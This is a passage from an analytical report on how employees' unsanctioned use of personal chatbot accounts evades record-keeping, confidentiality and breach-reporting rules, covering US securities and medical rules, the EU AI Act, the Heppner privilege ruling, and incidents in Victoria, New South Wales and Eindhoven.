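When an employee pastes a chatbot's answer into an official file, the file can look complete but be impossible to check. An investigator reconstructing the episode needs to know what the employee entered, what the chatbot answered, who did it, when, and how far that person relied on the answer. If the doctor with the discharge letter copies only the shortened version into the patient's record, the investigator can establish fairly reliably from the record who did it and when, but can learn little about what the doctor entered, what the chatbot answered, or how far the doctor relied on it.

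| What an investigator needs | In the patient's record | In the chat, while it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Input | At best an earlier draft of the letter | The draft and the doctor's instructions |
| Output | The version the doctor signed | The chatbot's original answer |
| Person | The doctor who signed | The account holder |
| Time | When the doctor signed | When the doctor sent the prompt |
| Reliance | A signature | Follow-up questions, if the doctor asked any |

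How much the doctor relied on the chatbot is the hardest thing to recover. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the signed letter shows what the doctor changed, but if nothing changed, the doctor may have checked every line or none. An archive of prompts therefore can't replace a short note in the patient's record, such as "shortened with ChatGPT, medication list checked". Clinicians at Johns Hopkins gave lower ratings to colleagues who used AI, so few doctors will want to write such a note.

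The chat could also show whether the doctor or the chatbot left a drug out of the letter, and so whether the hospital needs to warn other staff about using chatbots to shorten letters.

### Are prompts records under US securities rules?

American finance has unusually detailed record-keeping rules, and its regulators have fined firms heavily over employees' private text messages. Even there, nobody has settled whether a firm must keep its employees' chatbot prompts.

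Two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules govern the records of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must create, such as ledgers and order tickets, and Rule 17a-4 lists what they must preserve. Rule 17a-4 covers all communications a firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memoranda. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), that phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it.

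Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep true, accurate and current records of their advisory business. Its paragraph on written communications covers only certain subjects, including advice, client orders and movements of client money, so it is narrower than the broker-dealer rule. Broker-dealers must keep communications for three years and advisers for five, according to *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

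The duty to keep records is clear in some cases, such as when a broker pastes a chatbot's text into an email to a client. The firm has to keep that email no matter who or what wrote it. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that a chatbot's output can count as correspondence or as a communication with retail or institutional investors, depending on who receives it.

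The chatbot exchange that produced the email is harder to classify. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to write the firm's procedure for reviewing employees' own trades. The procedure lacks key elements. A regulator asks who wrote it, and the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the answers. This raises the question of whether the firm has failed to keep a record.

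There are three arguments that it hasn't. The first is that communication takes place between people, so a prompt is more like a database search or a spreadsheet command. The second is that a compliance procedure isn't part of the firm's "business as such", which is trading securities. The third is that the rule uses the phrase "including" internal memoranda, which Diamond and Sheridan suggest could be the only one-sided communications a firm must keep. This argument seems the weakest, since "including" normally introduces examples.

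Prompts go to an outside company whose staff may review some of them. Diamond and Sheridan support this point with *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 ruling that a defendant's chats were not privileged. They reason that the court could have ruled this way only if people could read the chats. But the judge did not find that anyone at the provider had read them, and relied on other grounds, including the company's right to collect and disclose them (Rakoff, 2026).

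They also point out, correctly, that the industry's self-regulatory body already treats chatbot messages to investors as communications. But those messages go to a person, whereas no one else was involved in the compliance officer's exchange with the software.

The best argument for requiring firms to keep the compliance officer's prompts is based on the purpose of the rules. The prompts would show an examiner how much care went into the procedure, and staff could hide shortcuts if firms didn't have to keep them. But a record-keeping rule can't cover everything that would interest an examiner, because it would then also cover conversations in the corridor.

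The SEC wrote in 2001 that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must preserve it. These criteria can conflict when the message goes to a chatbot. If an adviser enters a client's holdings and asks what to sell, the content is plainly the kind Rule 204-2 addresses, but the message has no audience in the usual sense. Asking a chatbot about a tax deadline is much like using a search engine, but this exchange is much less so.

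As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor the industry's own regulator had decided whether firms must keep chatbot prompts and answers, according to Saurack (2026) in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*. Saurack reports that firms are moving towards keeping them anyway, and suggests that firms treat any AI exchange involving customer information as a record by default. Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to allow only approved platforms that preserve both sides of the exchange.

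Personal accounts are a problem under either approach. If prompts count as records, the firm must keep them for three or five years, but an employee using a personal account can delete them at any time.

### What FINRA wrote about prompt logs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American broker-dealers, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025 with a new section on generative AI. Some law firms and vendors have since overstated how demanding that section is.

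FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms contemplating these tools "may want to consider" ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting". Storing logs is therefore optional in this list. *GenAI* also mentions tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, which would help an investigator who later wants to repeat a prompt.

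In the introduction to the same report, FINRA writes that the report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements" and that readers should not infer that firms must adopt practices that go beyond existing rules.

Mayer Brown's *FINRA Publishes 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* nevertheless says that firms "should also continuously monitor prompts, responses, and outputs", and gives logging as an example. Covington likewise writes that firms "should" monitor what goes into and comes out of these tools. This may be sound legal advice, but it isn't FINRA's wording. RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA's 2026 agenda* goes further. Citing the vendor Theta Lake, it calls AI governance and the supervision of private messaging "live supervisory expectations" that require documentation and controls. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations*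 (2025) kept FINRA's original phrase.

FINRA's suggestion also concerns tools that the firm has adopted, since the monitoring is meant to confirm that the tool still performs as expected. A firm can't monitor a personal account it doesn't know about. For those accounts, the older duties apply, which FINRA says cover AI as they do any other technology. A firm therefore can't treat the suggestion's soft wording as permission to ignore prompts. If a court or the SEC decided that prompts are communications, Rule 17a-4 would cover them without any change to FINRA's text.

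### The precedent of private text messages

The closest precedent is off-channel communication, meaning business messages sent through a medium the firm doesn't record, such as WhatsApp or ordinary texting. Employees used it for much the same reasons they now use chatbots, and it left the same gap in firms' records.

The SEC's campaign began in December 2021, when it announced that JPMorgan had admitted widespread record-keeping failures and would pay $125 million. In September 2022 it announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 Wall Street firms. The last large batch of penalties came in January 2025, when 12 firms agreed to pay more than $63 million in total.

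Published totals for the whole campaign vary. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 actions and more than $2 billion in fines collected by the SEC. SIFMA puts the total at more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. Sidley gives "over $1.1 billion" for the SEC and FINRA together since 2022, which is probably too low because the September 2022 batch alone came to that amount.

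The penalties fell on broker-dealers, investment advisers and other registered firms. The SEC did not fine WhatsApp's owner or any phone company, because the rules bind the securities firm, not the company whose app its employees use. By the same logic, a chatbot provider would not be liable under these rules when a broker pastes client data into a personal account. The rules reach some technology companies indirectly, because a company that stores a broker-dealer's official records must sign an undertaking for the regulator. SIFMA says some cloud providers refuse to sign. A consumer chatbot account involves no such undertaking.

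Individual employees can be liable too, as a case against the broker-dealer Arete Wealth Management shows. The SEC accused several of the firm's former representatives of selling an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and of texting about it so that the firm would not see the messages. It charged the firm with failing to keep those messages and the representatives with aiding that failure.

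Arete asked the court to dismiss the record-keeping charge. It argued that "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that the SEC had tried to extend the rule to text messages through settlements without giving clear guidance. In late February 2026, a federal judge in Illinois rejected these arguments. The messages concerned customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, which the judge readily recognised as a broker-dealer's business. Arete also pointed out that SEC commissioners had criticised such cases, but the judge applied the rules as currently written.

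The ruling on the employees may matter more for chatbots. The representatives knew that Arete had a policy against texting and texted anyway. The judge inferred from this that they knew the firm would not retain the messages, and found that enough for the charge to go ahead. A broker who knowingly breaks a ban on personal chatbot accounts would be in a similar position, but only if prompts count as records. The ruling also came early in the case, when the judge had to take the SEC's allegations as true.

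The SEC has since become less keen on such cases. In September 2024, two commissioners dissented from one settlement because "it does not appear that firms have an achievable path to compliance". Paul Atkins, who now chairs the commission, has also criticised the campaign. As of March 2026, the SEC had brought no similar action since January 2025. But it has refused to undo earlier settlements, and it continued to pursue the charge against Arete when it could have dropped it. In January 2026, FINRA fined another firm $750,000 for off-channel messages.

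In July 2026, the SEC put amendments to both rules on its agenda, including a clarification of "business as such". Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) lists October 2026 as the expected date for both proposals but adds that most practitioners don't take such dates seriously. The SEC labels the amendments "deregulatory", so Sidley expects them to narrow what firms must keep. Narrower rules could exclude prompts altogether. Fund companies have lobbied for a change. In ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), the president of their trade body complained of "vastly disproportionate penalties" for texting on personal devices.

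Unlike a text message, a chat with ChatGPT leaves no copy with another person. A client who receives a broker's text can hand it to a regulator, but if an employee deletes a chat, the only remaining copy is the provider's, which is kept only for a short time.

### Medical records

Medical record-keeping rules mostly concern the finished entry. Under Medicare's conditions for participating hospitals, each entry in a patient's record must be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for it, and the hospital must keep the record for at least five years. A discharge letter can meet these requirements even if ChatGPT wrote most of it, because the conditions don't require doctors to record which tools they used.

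HIPAA also requires hospitals to log activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. Hospitals keep access logs for their own record systems, but they can hardly log activity in a doctor's private ChatGPT account, even after the doctor has entered patient information there.

The gap can also affect patients who ask for their records. HIPAA gives them a right to see records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, if the hospital or someone acting for it maintains those records. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses and orders a scan because of the answer. The chat influenced the decision, but it is stored in a private account that the hospital doesn't maintain. A patient who requested the complete file would probably receive the scan and the doctor's notes without learning that a chatbot was involved.

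Filing every prompt in the patient's record wouldn't be sensible. Most of the AI users Bagla and colleagues surveyed asked clinical questions, and doctors who look up a side effect in a textbook don't add the page to the record. A reasonable rule would be to keep exchanges that contain patient information or change a decision. Hospitals can apply such a rule only to accounts they can see, which is another reason to use managed accounts.

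### Public records and the EU's AI Act

Public-records laws usually define records broadly. The US Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business, if it is worth preserving as evidence of what the agency did. An official's chatbot prompt about a draft regulation could easily qualify.

The act's specific rule on private accounts is less likely to cover chatbots. An official who sends a work message from a private account must copy it to an official account or forward it there within 20 days. However, the act defines electronic messages as those on systems for "communicating between individuals". A chatbot is arguably not such a system, for the same reason that a prompt may not be a "communication" under Rule 17a-4. The official might therefore have no duty to forward a chat even when it is a federal record.

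British freedom-of-information law covers information that a public authority holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf. In 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* used it to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. So the public can obtain chats that a department knows about. If an official never mentions a personal account, staff answering a request will search the department's own systems and report, in good faith, that they found nothing. This illustrates Butler's warning that legislators didn't have outside AI platforms in mind.

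The EU's AI Act imposes a more specific duty, but it applies to few of the cases described here. Article 26 requires deployers, roughly the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that EU financial law already requires.

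Two conditions limit the duty to keep logs. The system must count as high-risk, which generally depends on its purpose. Assessing whether somebody qualifies for public benefits or a loan is high-risk, while shortening a letter normally isn't. The deployer must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". When a benefits officer uses a personal account to assess a claim, the provider holds the logs and the officer can see only the chat history. The authority can't keep these logs because it never had them, though it may have broken other duties by letting this happen.

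Like the American rules, Article 26 therefore works best for tools that the employer has set up itself.

### How long providers keep chats, and who can obtain them

OpenAI and Anthropic normally remove a consumer chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, so the employee largely decides how long the evidence lasts. An employee who never deletes chats may have a better record of their chatbot work than their employer does, at least until they change jobs or close the account.

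The employee can copy or export the chats and hand them over. If the employee refuses, the employer usually has to go to court, since American law limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily. Investigators with a warrant can seize the employee's devices and may not need the provider.

In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The requirement ended for new chats that September. For several months, the order overrode OpenAI's promise to ordinary users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, even though those users were not parties to the case.

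The plaintiffs next sought 20 million conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that concerned the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected that proposal, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. National Law Review (2026) calls the result a significant victory for the plaintiffs in what were by then 16 combined lawsuits. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

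The sample of ChatGPT logs that OpenAI was ordered to turn over excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business accounts, as well as customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). That left consumer accounts, the kind that employees use without approval. If a doctor pasted a letter into a personal account in 2024 instead of the hospital's Enterprise workspace, that conversation could in principle have been included in the sample.

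Any one letter was unlikely to be among the chats produced, since twenty million chats over two years is about 27,000 a day, a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic. The headline of MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) indicates that OpenAI also had to remove identifying details first. This protects patients, but it may work less well when the facts themselves can identify someone, as with a rare disease or a confidential merger.

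None of this gives a hospital a way to find its own staff's chats. The plaintiffs in the copyright dispute received a random, anonymised sample, which wouldn't let a hospital identify the few conversations it needs from one account. The hospital would have to know the account and the approximate date, and act before the provider deleted the chats. A preservation order might keep them longer, but it wouldn't by itself give the hospital access.

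### Are chats with a consumer chatbot confidential?

In 2026, American courts began to decide whether people can keep their chatbot conversations out of legal proceedings. The most detailed ruling, *Heppner*, is unfavourable to users but narrower than some accounts suggest.

Bradley Heppner, a former company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents who searched his home seized devices and papers that included about 31 documents recording these chats. He claimed the documents were privileged, partly because he had entered information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

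Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and he considered that enough to defeat the claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy at the time, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Whether Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of legal advice was a closer question for Rakoff, but Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

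A second protection, the work-product doctrine, covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't apply because neither a lawyer nor anyone acting on a lawyer's instructions had prepared the documents. He disagreed with an earlier decision from the same district that took a broader view of who can create work product, so other judges there may not follow him.

The ruling leaves room for other outcomes. Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, including what happens when a lawyer uses the tool, when the tool isn't public or when the provider has a different privacy policy. The last two matter most here because managed accounts usually have contracts that restrict training and disclosure. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*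 (2026) calls it an overstatement to say that using AI automatically waives privilege.

A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same winter. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, it protected work that a party without a lawyer had done with ChatGPT, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. The two rulings can be reconciled, partly because a party without a lawyer prepares the case personally and has no lawyer to give instructions. Work product also generally keeps its protection unless it is disclosed to an opponent or is likely to reach one, whereas telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege.

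Rakoff quoted Stein's January order in the OpenAI case, which said that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily gave to a chatbot company. But Stein also approved how Wang had weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, which implies that users have some privacy interest in them. Together, the rulings give users some protection, but less than they may expect from a private login.

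An employer may be unable to get a chat from an employee's personal account for an audit, even though an investigator or an opponent in court may be able to obtain it. The Rotterdam ruling on a message to a defence lawyer suggests that this problem also arises outside the United States.

*Heppner* concerned a man who disclosed his own secrets, so it doesn't settle what happens when an employee discloses someone else's. If a junior lawyer breaks the firm's rules by pasting a client's memo into a personal chatbot account, the privilege belongs to the client, who neither approved the disclosure nor knew about it. American courts don't always treat an unauthorised disclosure as the client's waiver, so the client may still be able to claim privilege. But to argue this, the firm would need to establish what the lawyer entered, and the chat may be the only record of it.

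## Why do incidents go unnoticed or come to light late?

An organisation's duty to report an incident usually begins when it learns of the incident. If an employee uses a personal chatbot account, the only person certain to know is the employee, who also has the most reason to keep quiet. Even after finding out, employers in the best-documented cases could often reconstruct only part of what staff had entered.

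### When the duty to report begins

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible, to the data protection authority |
| US HIPAA breach rule | The hospital or other covered organisation | Discovering the breach, or the day it would have done so with reasonable diligence | 60 days at most, to the patients |
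| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The provider or deployer becoming aware of a serious incident | Normally 15 days at most, to the market surveillance authority |
| Duty of candour in England | The hospital or other registered care provider | Becoming aware of a notifiable safety incident | As soon as reasonably practicable, to the patient or family |

Entering a patient's details into a public chatbot can be a data breach under the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority has received more reports of breaches involving workplace chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons. The Dutch IT news site Computable describes one report from a family doctors' practice and another from a telecoms company, where an employee had entered a file containing customers' addresses.

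An organisation must notify the authority if a breach puts people's rights and freedoms at risk, according to a Dutch government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). European regulators generally treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A hospital that learns in June that a letter was pasted into a chatbot in January can therefore still meet the 72-hour notification limit, though the regulator may ask why the hospital had no way of finding out sooner.

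HIPAA is more explicit about whose knowledge counts. It treats a hospital as knowing of a breach once any member of staff knows, other than the person who committed it. If the doctor with the discharge letter tells nobody, the 60 days don't start unless a reasonably diligent hospital would have found the upload. But if the doctor shows a nurse how to shorten letters with ChatGPT, and the nurse sees a patient's name on the screen, the 60 days may start that day even though no manager has heard about it.

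Article 73 of the AI Act is unlikely to bring incidents from ordinary chatbot use to light, because it covers only serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, involving high-risk systems. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Shortening letters isn't normally a high-risk use, so if a chatbot left a drug out of a patient's letter, the omission would fall outside this duty however badly it harmed the patient. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

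Patient-safety rules cover harm from a faulty discharge letter, but a hospital can comply with them without learning that a chatbot was involved. If a letter written with a chatbot leaves out a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke, the hospital has to tell the family what went wrong. It could honestly describe the omission as a medication error by the doctor who signed the letter.

### From harm to report

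An incident reaches someone who can act on it only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a chatbot and reports it. Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds, so the following rates are illustrative.

Suppose unsanctioned chatbot use causes 100 harmful incidents. People notice 50 of them. Investigators trace a fifth of those to a chatbot, which leaves ten, and the employer reports half of the ten. Only five of the original 100 incidents are then visible as chatbot incidents:

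0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

The 40 incidents that people noticed but didn't trace to a chatbot may still appear in the statistics. If the employer reports half of these as well, regulators receive 20 reports of what look like ordinary mistakes and five that mention a chatbot.

With these numbers, improving tracing would help most. If investigators traced every incident they noticed, 25% of all incidents would be visible. Either noticing every incident or reporting every traced one would, alone, raise the share to only 10%.

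The real rates surely vary with the kind of incident. A patient's death may prompt an investigation that uncovers the chat, while a slightly wrong date in a letter probably won't. Data leaks also tend to come to light in a different order. The first sign may be an alert that already identifies ChatGPT, which makes tracing easy, but finding out whether anyone misused the data can be very hard.

### Odd wording in a court report

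The most detailed official account of such an incident is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the information and privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria. The worker, employed by the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences.

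The report mentioned that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Elsewhere it presented the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after the department submitted it, a department lawyer read it before another hearing and suspected ChatGPT because of the unusual language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change the court's decisions about the child.

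A week is fairly quick, but the worker's use of ChatGPT had been common knowledge in the team for three or four months, possibly longer. Colleagues said the worker had demonstrated it to them and typed in clients' names. Under a rule like HIPAA's, their knowledge could have started the notification period at the first demonstration.

The department notified OVIC in December 2023. OVIC doesn't date the court report, but it lists guidance issued on 25 October among the department's responses to the incident. If the guidance did follow the incident, at least five weeks passed before the department notified OVIC.

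The investigators never established for certain what the worker had entered. The worker admitted to using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and then resigned, which limited further questioning. The department's logs recorded visits to the website but not the conversations. OVIC wrote that it was "impossible to objectively verify" the inputs. It concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names, partly because names appeared throughout the suspicious passages, and partly because the worker wanted to save time and would have saved little by removing every name and putting it back afterwards.

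The report would have been a privacy problem even without the names. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), from the regulator OVIC, treats personal information that a chatbot generates as newly collected. The department therefore had a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that ChatGPT's description of the parents was accurate.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100, such as American spelling, overly positive descriptions and strange terminology. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, which was a wider problem in the unit. The 100 could therefore include cases where nobody used a chatbot and leave out some where a chatbot wrote well. This kind of review has probably become harder, because current chatbots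 write better prose than ChatGPT did in 2023 and can easily use Australian spelling.

Asking staff revealed even less. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened ChatGPT's website on a department device in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

In New South Wales, investigators could reconstruct much more because the upload was a single file. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information from a programme that buys back, rebuilds or raises flood-prone homes, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

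The authority told the public more than six months later, on a public holiday. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported at the time that the breach had exposed the data of up to 3,000 people. Forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031. The file had 12,000 rows, or about six per person, so its row count would have been a poor guide to the number of victims.

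The authority's notice gives the dates of the upload but not when or how anyone discovered it. The six months could therefore be mostly a period when nobody knew, mostly an investigation, or some of each. Better monitoring would have shortened only the time before discovery. An independent review of the authority recommended clearer decision-making structures, among other things, which hints that some of the delay may have come after the discovery.

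It is also uncertain what happened to the data afterwards. In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority reported no evidence that the information had become public but could not rule it out. The later notice still reports no such evidence, and the state's cyber security agency continues to monitor the internet and the dark web. This monitoring can't detect copies that people have made and kept private.

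### Thirty days of uploads in Eindhoven

The Dutch city of Eindhoven looked for such incidents, and its analysis showed that staff had uploaded many files containing personal data to public AI websites. The files included CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on care for children and families. The city reported the breach to the data protection authority on 23 October 2025.

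Eindhoven analysed only 30 days of staff uploads, according to *Privacy and LLMs*, which draws on a letter to the city council and was written by Lintermans, the co-founder of an AI training company. The city could not determine how much staff had uploaded before that, most likely because its logs went back no further, so it could not inform the affected people personally. Westhoeve also describes the scope of the leak as unclear.

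Any count from those 30 days is therefore a minimum. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years, so the sample covers about 3% of the time staff could have used it. Multiplying the result by 35 wouldn't give a reliable total, because staff probably used chatbots much less at first.

An employer without logs of chatbot use depends on its employee's account of what was entered. In Victoria, the worker denied entering personal information, and the regulator did not believe the denial. The Dutch authority's annual breach report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), describes a similar problem at an IT supplier that had too few logs to establish what an attacker had stolen. The supplier relied on the attacker's claims, and as a result some of its clients wrongly believed that their customers' and employees' data were safe. The authority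 expects organisations to assume the worst when the extent of a cyberattack is in doubt.

Eindhoven could have given a better count if it had kept detailed logs for longer, but the Lombardy decision shows that privacy law limits how long employers can keep such logs. The city also asked OpenAI to delete the files, which put evidence at risk, as in the Washington State case.

### Which incidents become public

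At Johns Hopkins and in Washington State, the employers informed patients or their families, and in the CISA case officials talked to a reporter. The known incidents are those that someone eventually disclosed, so they can't show how many others remain hidden.

A Dutch study of a related problem, municipal officials' misuse of residents' personal data, gives some idea of what employers miss. For *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens visited three municipalities and questioned 29 municipal data protection officers. Municipalities often found out about misuse only when a resident or the government's internal investigators alerted them. Some that discovered misuse did not treat it as a data breach.

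The study covered misuse of personal data in general, not chatbots specifically. A resident may realise that an official has looked up their file, for instance when a neighbour who works for the city knows something private. The resident has no similar way to notice that someone has pasted the file into ChatGPT, so outsiders probably detect even fewer of these incidents. Court filings with invented citations are easier to catch because the other side looks up the cases.

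Fear of punishment can also keep employees from coming forward. Westhoeve recommends enforcing AI policies consistently, but warns that people who expect to be punished for every error may hide their mistakes. An employer could address this by treating prompt admission more leniently than concealment, which would also bring in reports while the chat still exists.

### IBM's figures for 2025 and 2026

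IBM's annual data breach studies seem to show a steep rise in incidents. IBM (2025) said that one in five organisations had reported a breach due to shadow AI. A year later, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) wrote that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled, to 43%.

All 600 organisations in the first study and all 602 in the second had suffered a data breach, so neither percentage can be applied to organisations in general, most of which may have had no breach that year.

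The two figures may also have different denominators. IBM's 2025 wording refers to organisations, while Cybersecurity Dive's refers to incidents. Suppose ten organisations each have one ordinary incident, and two of them also have four shadow AI incidents each. Shadow AI then affects 20% of the organisations but accounts for 8 of the 18 incidents, or 44%. A change in what IBM counted could produce the whole increase, though nothing shows that it did. Emerging Europe compares the 43% with 20% for the previous year but doesn't make clear what either is a percentage of.

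The wording on causes also differs. A breach "due to" shadow AI presumably would not have happened without it, but an incident "involving" shadow AI might have happened anyway.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five organisations reported an AI-related breach, which IBM defines as an attack on AI models or applications. The comparable figure for 2025 was 13%. The 2025 figure for shadow AI was also one in five, but it measures something different, and comparing it with the 2026 figure would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

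The Ponemon Institute carries out the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM also sells security products that the findings favour. The researchers chose organisations by judgement, not at random, and each year's study uses a different sample. They say the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. These may have fewer incidents but notice a larger share of them, so it's hard to tell whether the 43% is too high or too low.

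The studies also provide little evidence about cases like an employee pasting one letter into a chatbot. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million in the 2026 study, which suggests that those breaches were much larger failures.

Many of the organisations had no regular means of finding unsanctioned use. In 2026, 29% reported regular audits for it. IBM's figure for 2025 was 34%, but only among organisations that had an AI governance policy. These made up 37% of the total, so the 34% amounts to about 13% of all the organisations in the study. Emerging Europe describes the change from 34% to 29% as a fall, but if the 29% refers to the whole sample, audits became more common.

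### Incident databases and device reports

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, includes the Victorian case and reproduces the executive summary of OVIC's report. That entry exists because a regulator investigated and published its findings. If a hospital handles a similar incident internally and tells only the patient, the database normally has nothing public to record.

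American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, once they become aware of them. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't legally a medical device because its provider doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment, so the hospital would have no device to report. Staff can still report a problem voluntarily, but only if they know about the chatbot.

Official lists of data breaches include some chatbot cases, mainly large ones. The US health department publishes individual entries for HIPAA breaches that affect 500 or more people. The Johns Hopkins upload exceeds that threshold, with 3,182 patients, but the two in Washington State involved only 12 and four. A doctor who pastes one discharge letter at a time may go on for months without reaching 500.

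Organisations in the Netherlands reported 39,407 data breaches in 2025, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The AI chapter in its report for that year is about criminals who use AI for phishing. Reporting a breach doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. In 2024 the authority received 37,839 reports, examined 11,024 of them more closely and investigated only 28, fewer than one in a thousand of all reports, according to the Eerste Kamer.

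Nobody seems to have estimated what share of chatbot incidents any of these collections captures. For small incidents on personal accounts, it is probably close to zero.

### Is most unsanctioned use harmless?

Perhaps few incidents come to light because few occur, and the Victorian review gives this some support. Apart from the court report, the department's reviewers found no case in which suspected ChatGPT use had a comparable effect on the assessment of risk to a child. OVIC looked at nine examples and agreed. Several of the Australian infrastructure managers also considered their incidents minor. A lot of unsanctioned use involves rewording emails and similar tasks, which can do little damage if the text isn't confidential.

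But the reviewers were judging harm to the quality of the assessments. OVIC thought staff had probably entered personal information in other cases too, which would mean they had disclosed highly sensitive information to OpenAI without authorisation. Such a disclosure can upset people even if nobody misuses the data. The mother, father and carer in the court case described feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they learned of it.

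The review also can't rule out rare but serious errors. If 100 randomly chosen cases contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers picked these cases for their odd wording, not at random, so they might have missed a fluent report with a dangerous mistake.

In IBM's 2026 figures, 49% of shadow-AI incidents led to data loss or compromise. These incidents had already attracted enough attention to count as security incidents, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often ordinary use causes harm.

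Suppose staff in some sector paste confidential text into chatbots 100,000 times in a year, and the regulator receives ten reports of harm. If half of all harmful incidents are reported, there were 20, but if only 5% are, there were 200. Most use could well be harmless, since even 200 incidents would be only 0.2% of the total, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether there had been 20 or 200.

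OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for its child-protection staff until November 2026, without waiting for better figures. The errors in the court report had not affected the outcome, but OVIC acted because a single wrong assessment could leave a child in danger.

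## Who is accountable when an employee broke the rules?

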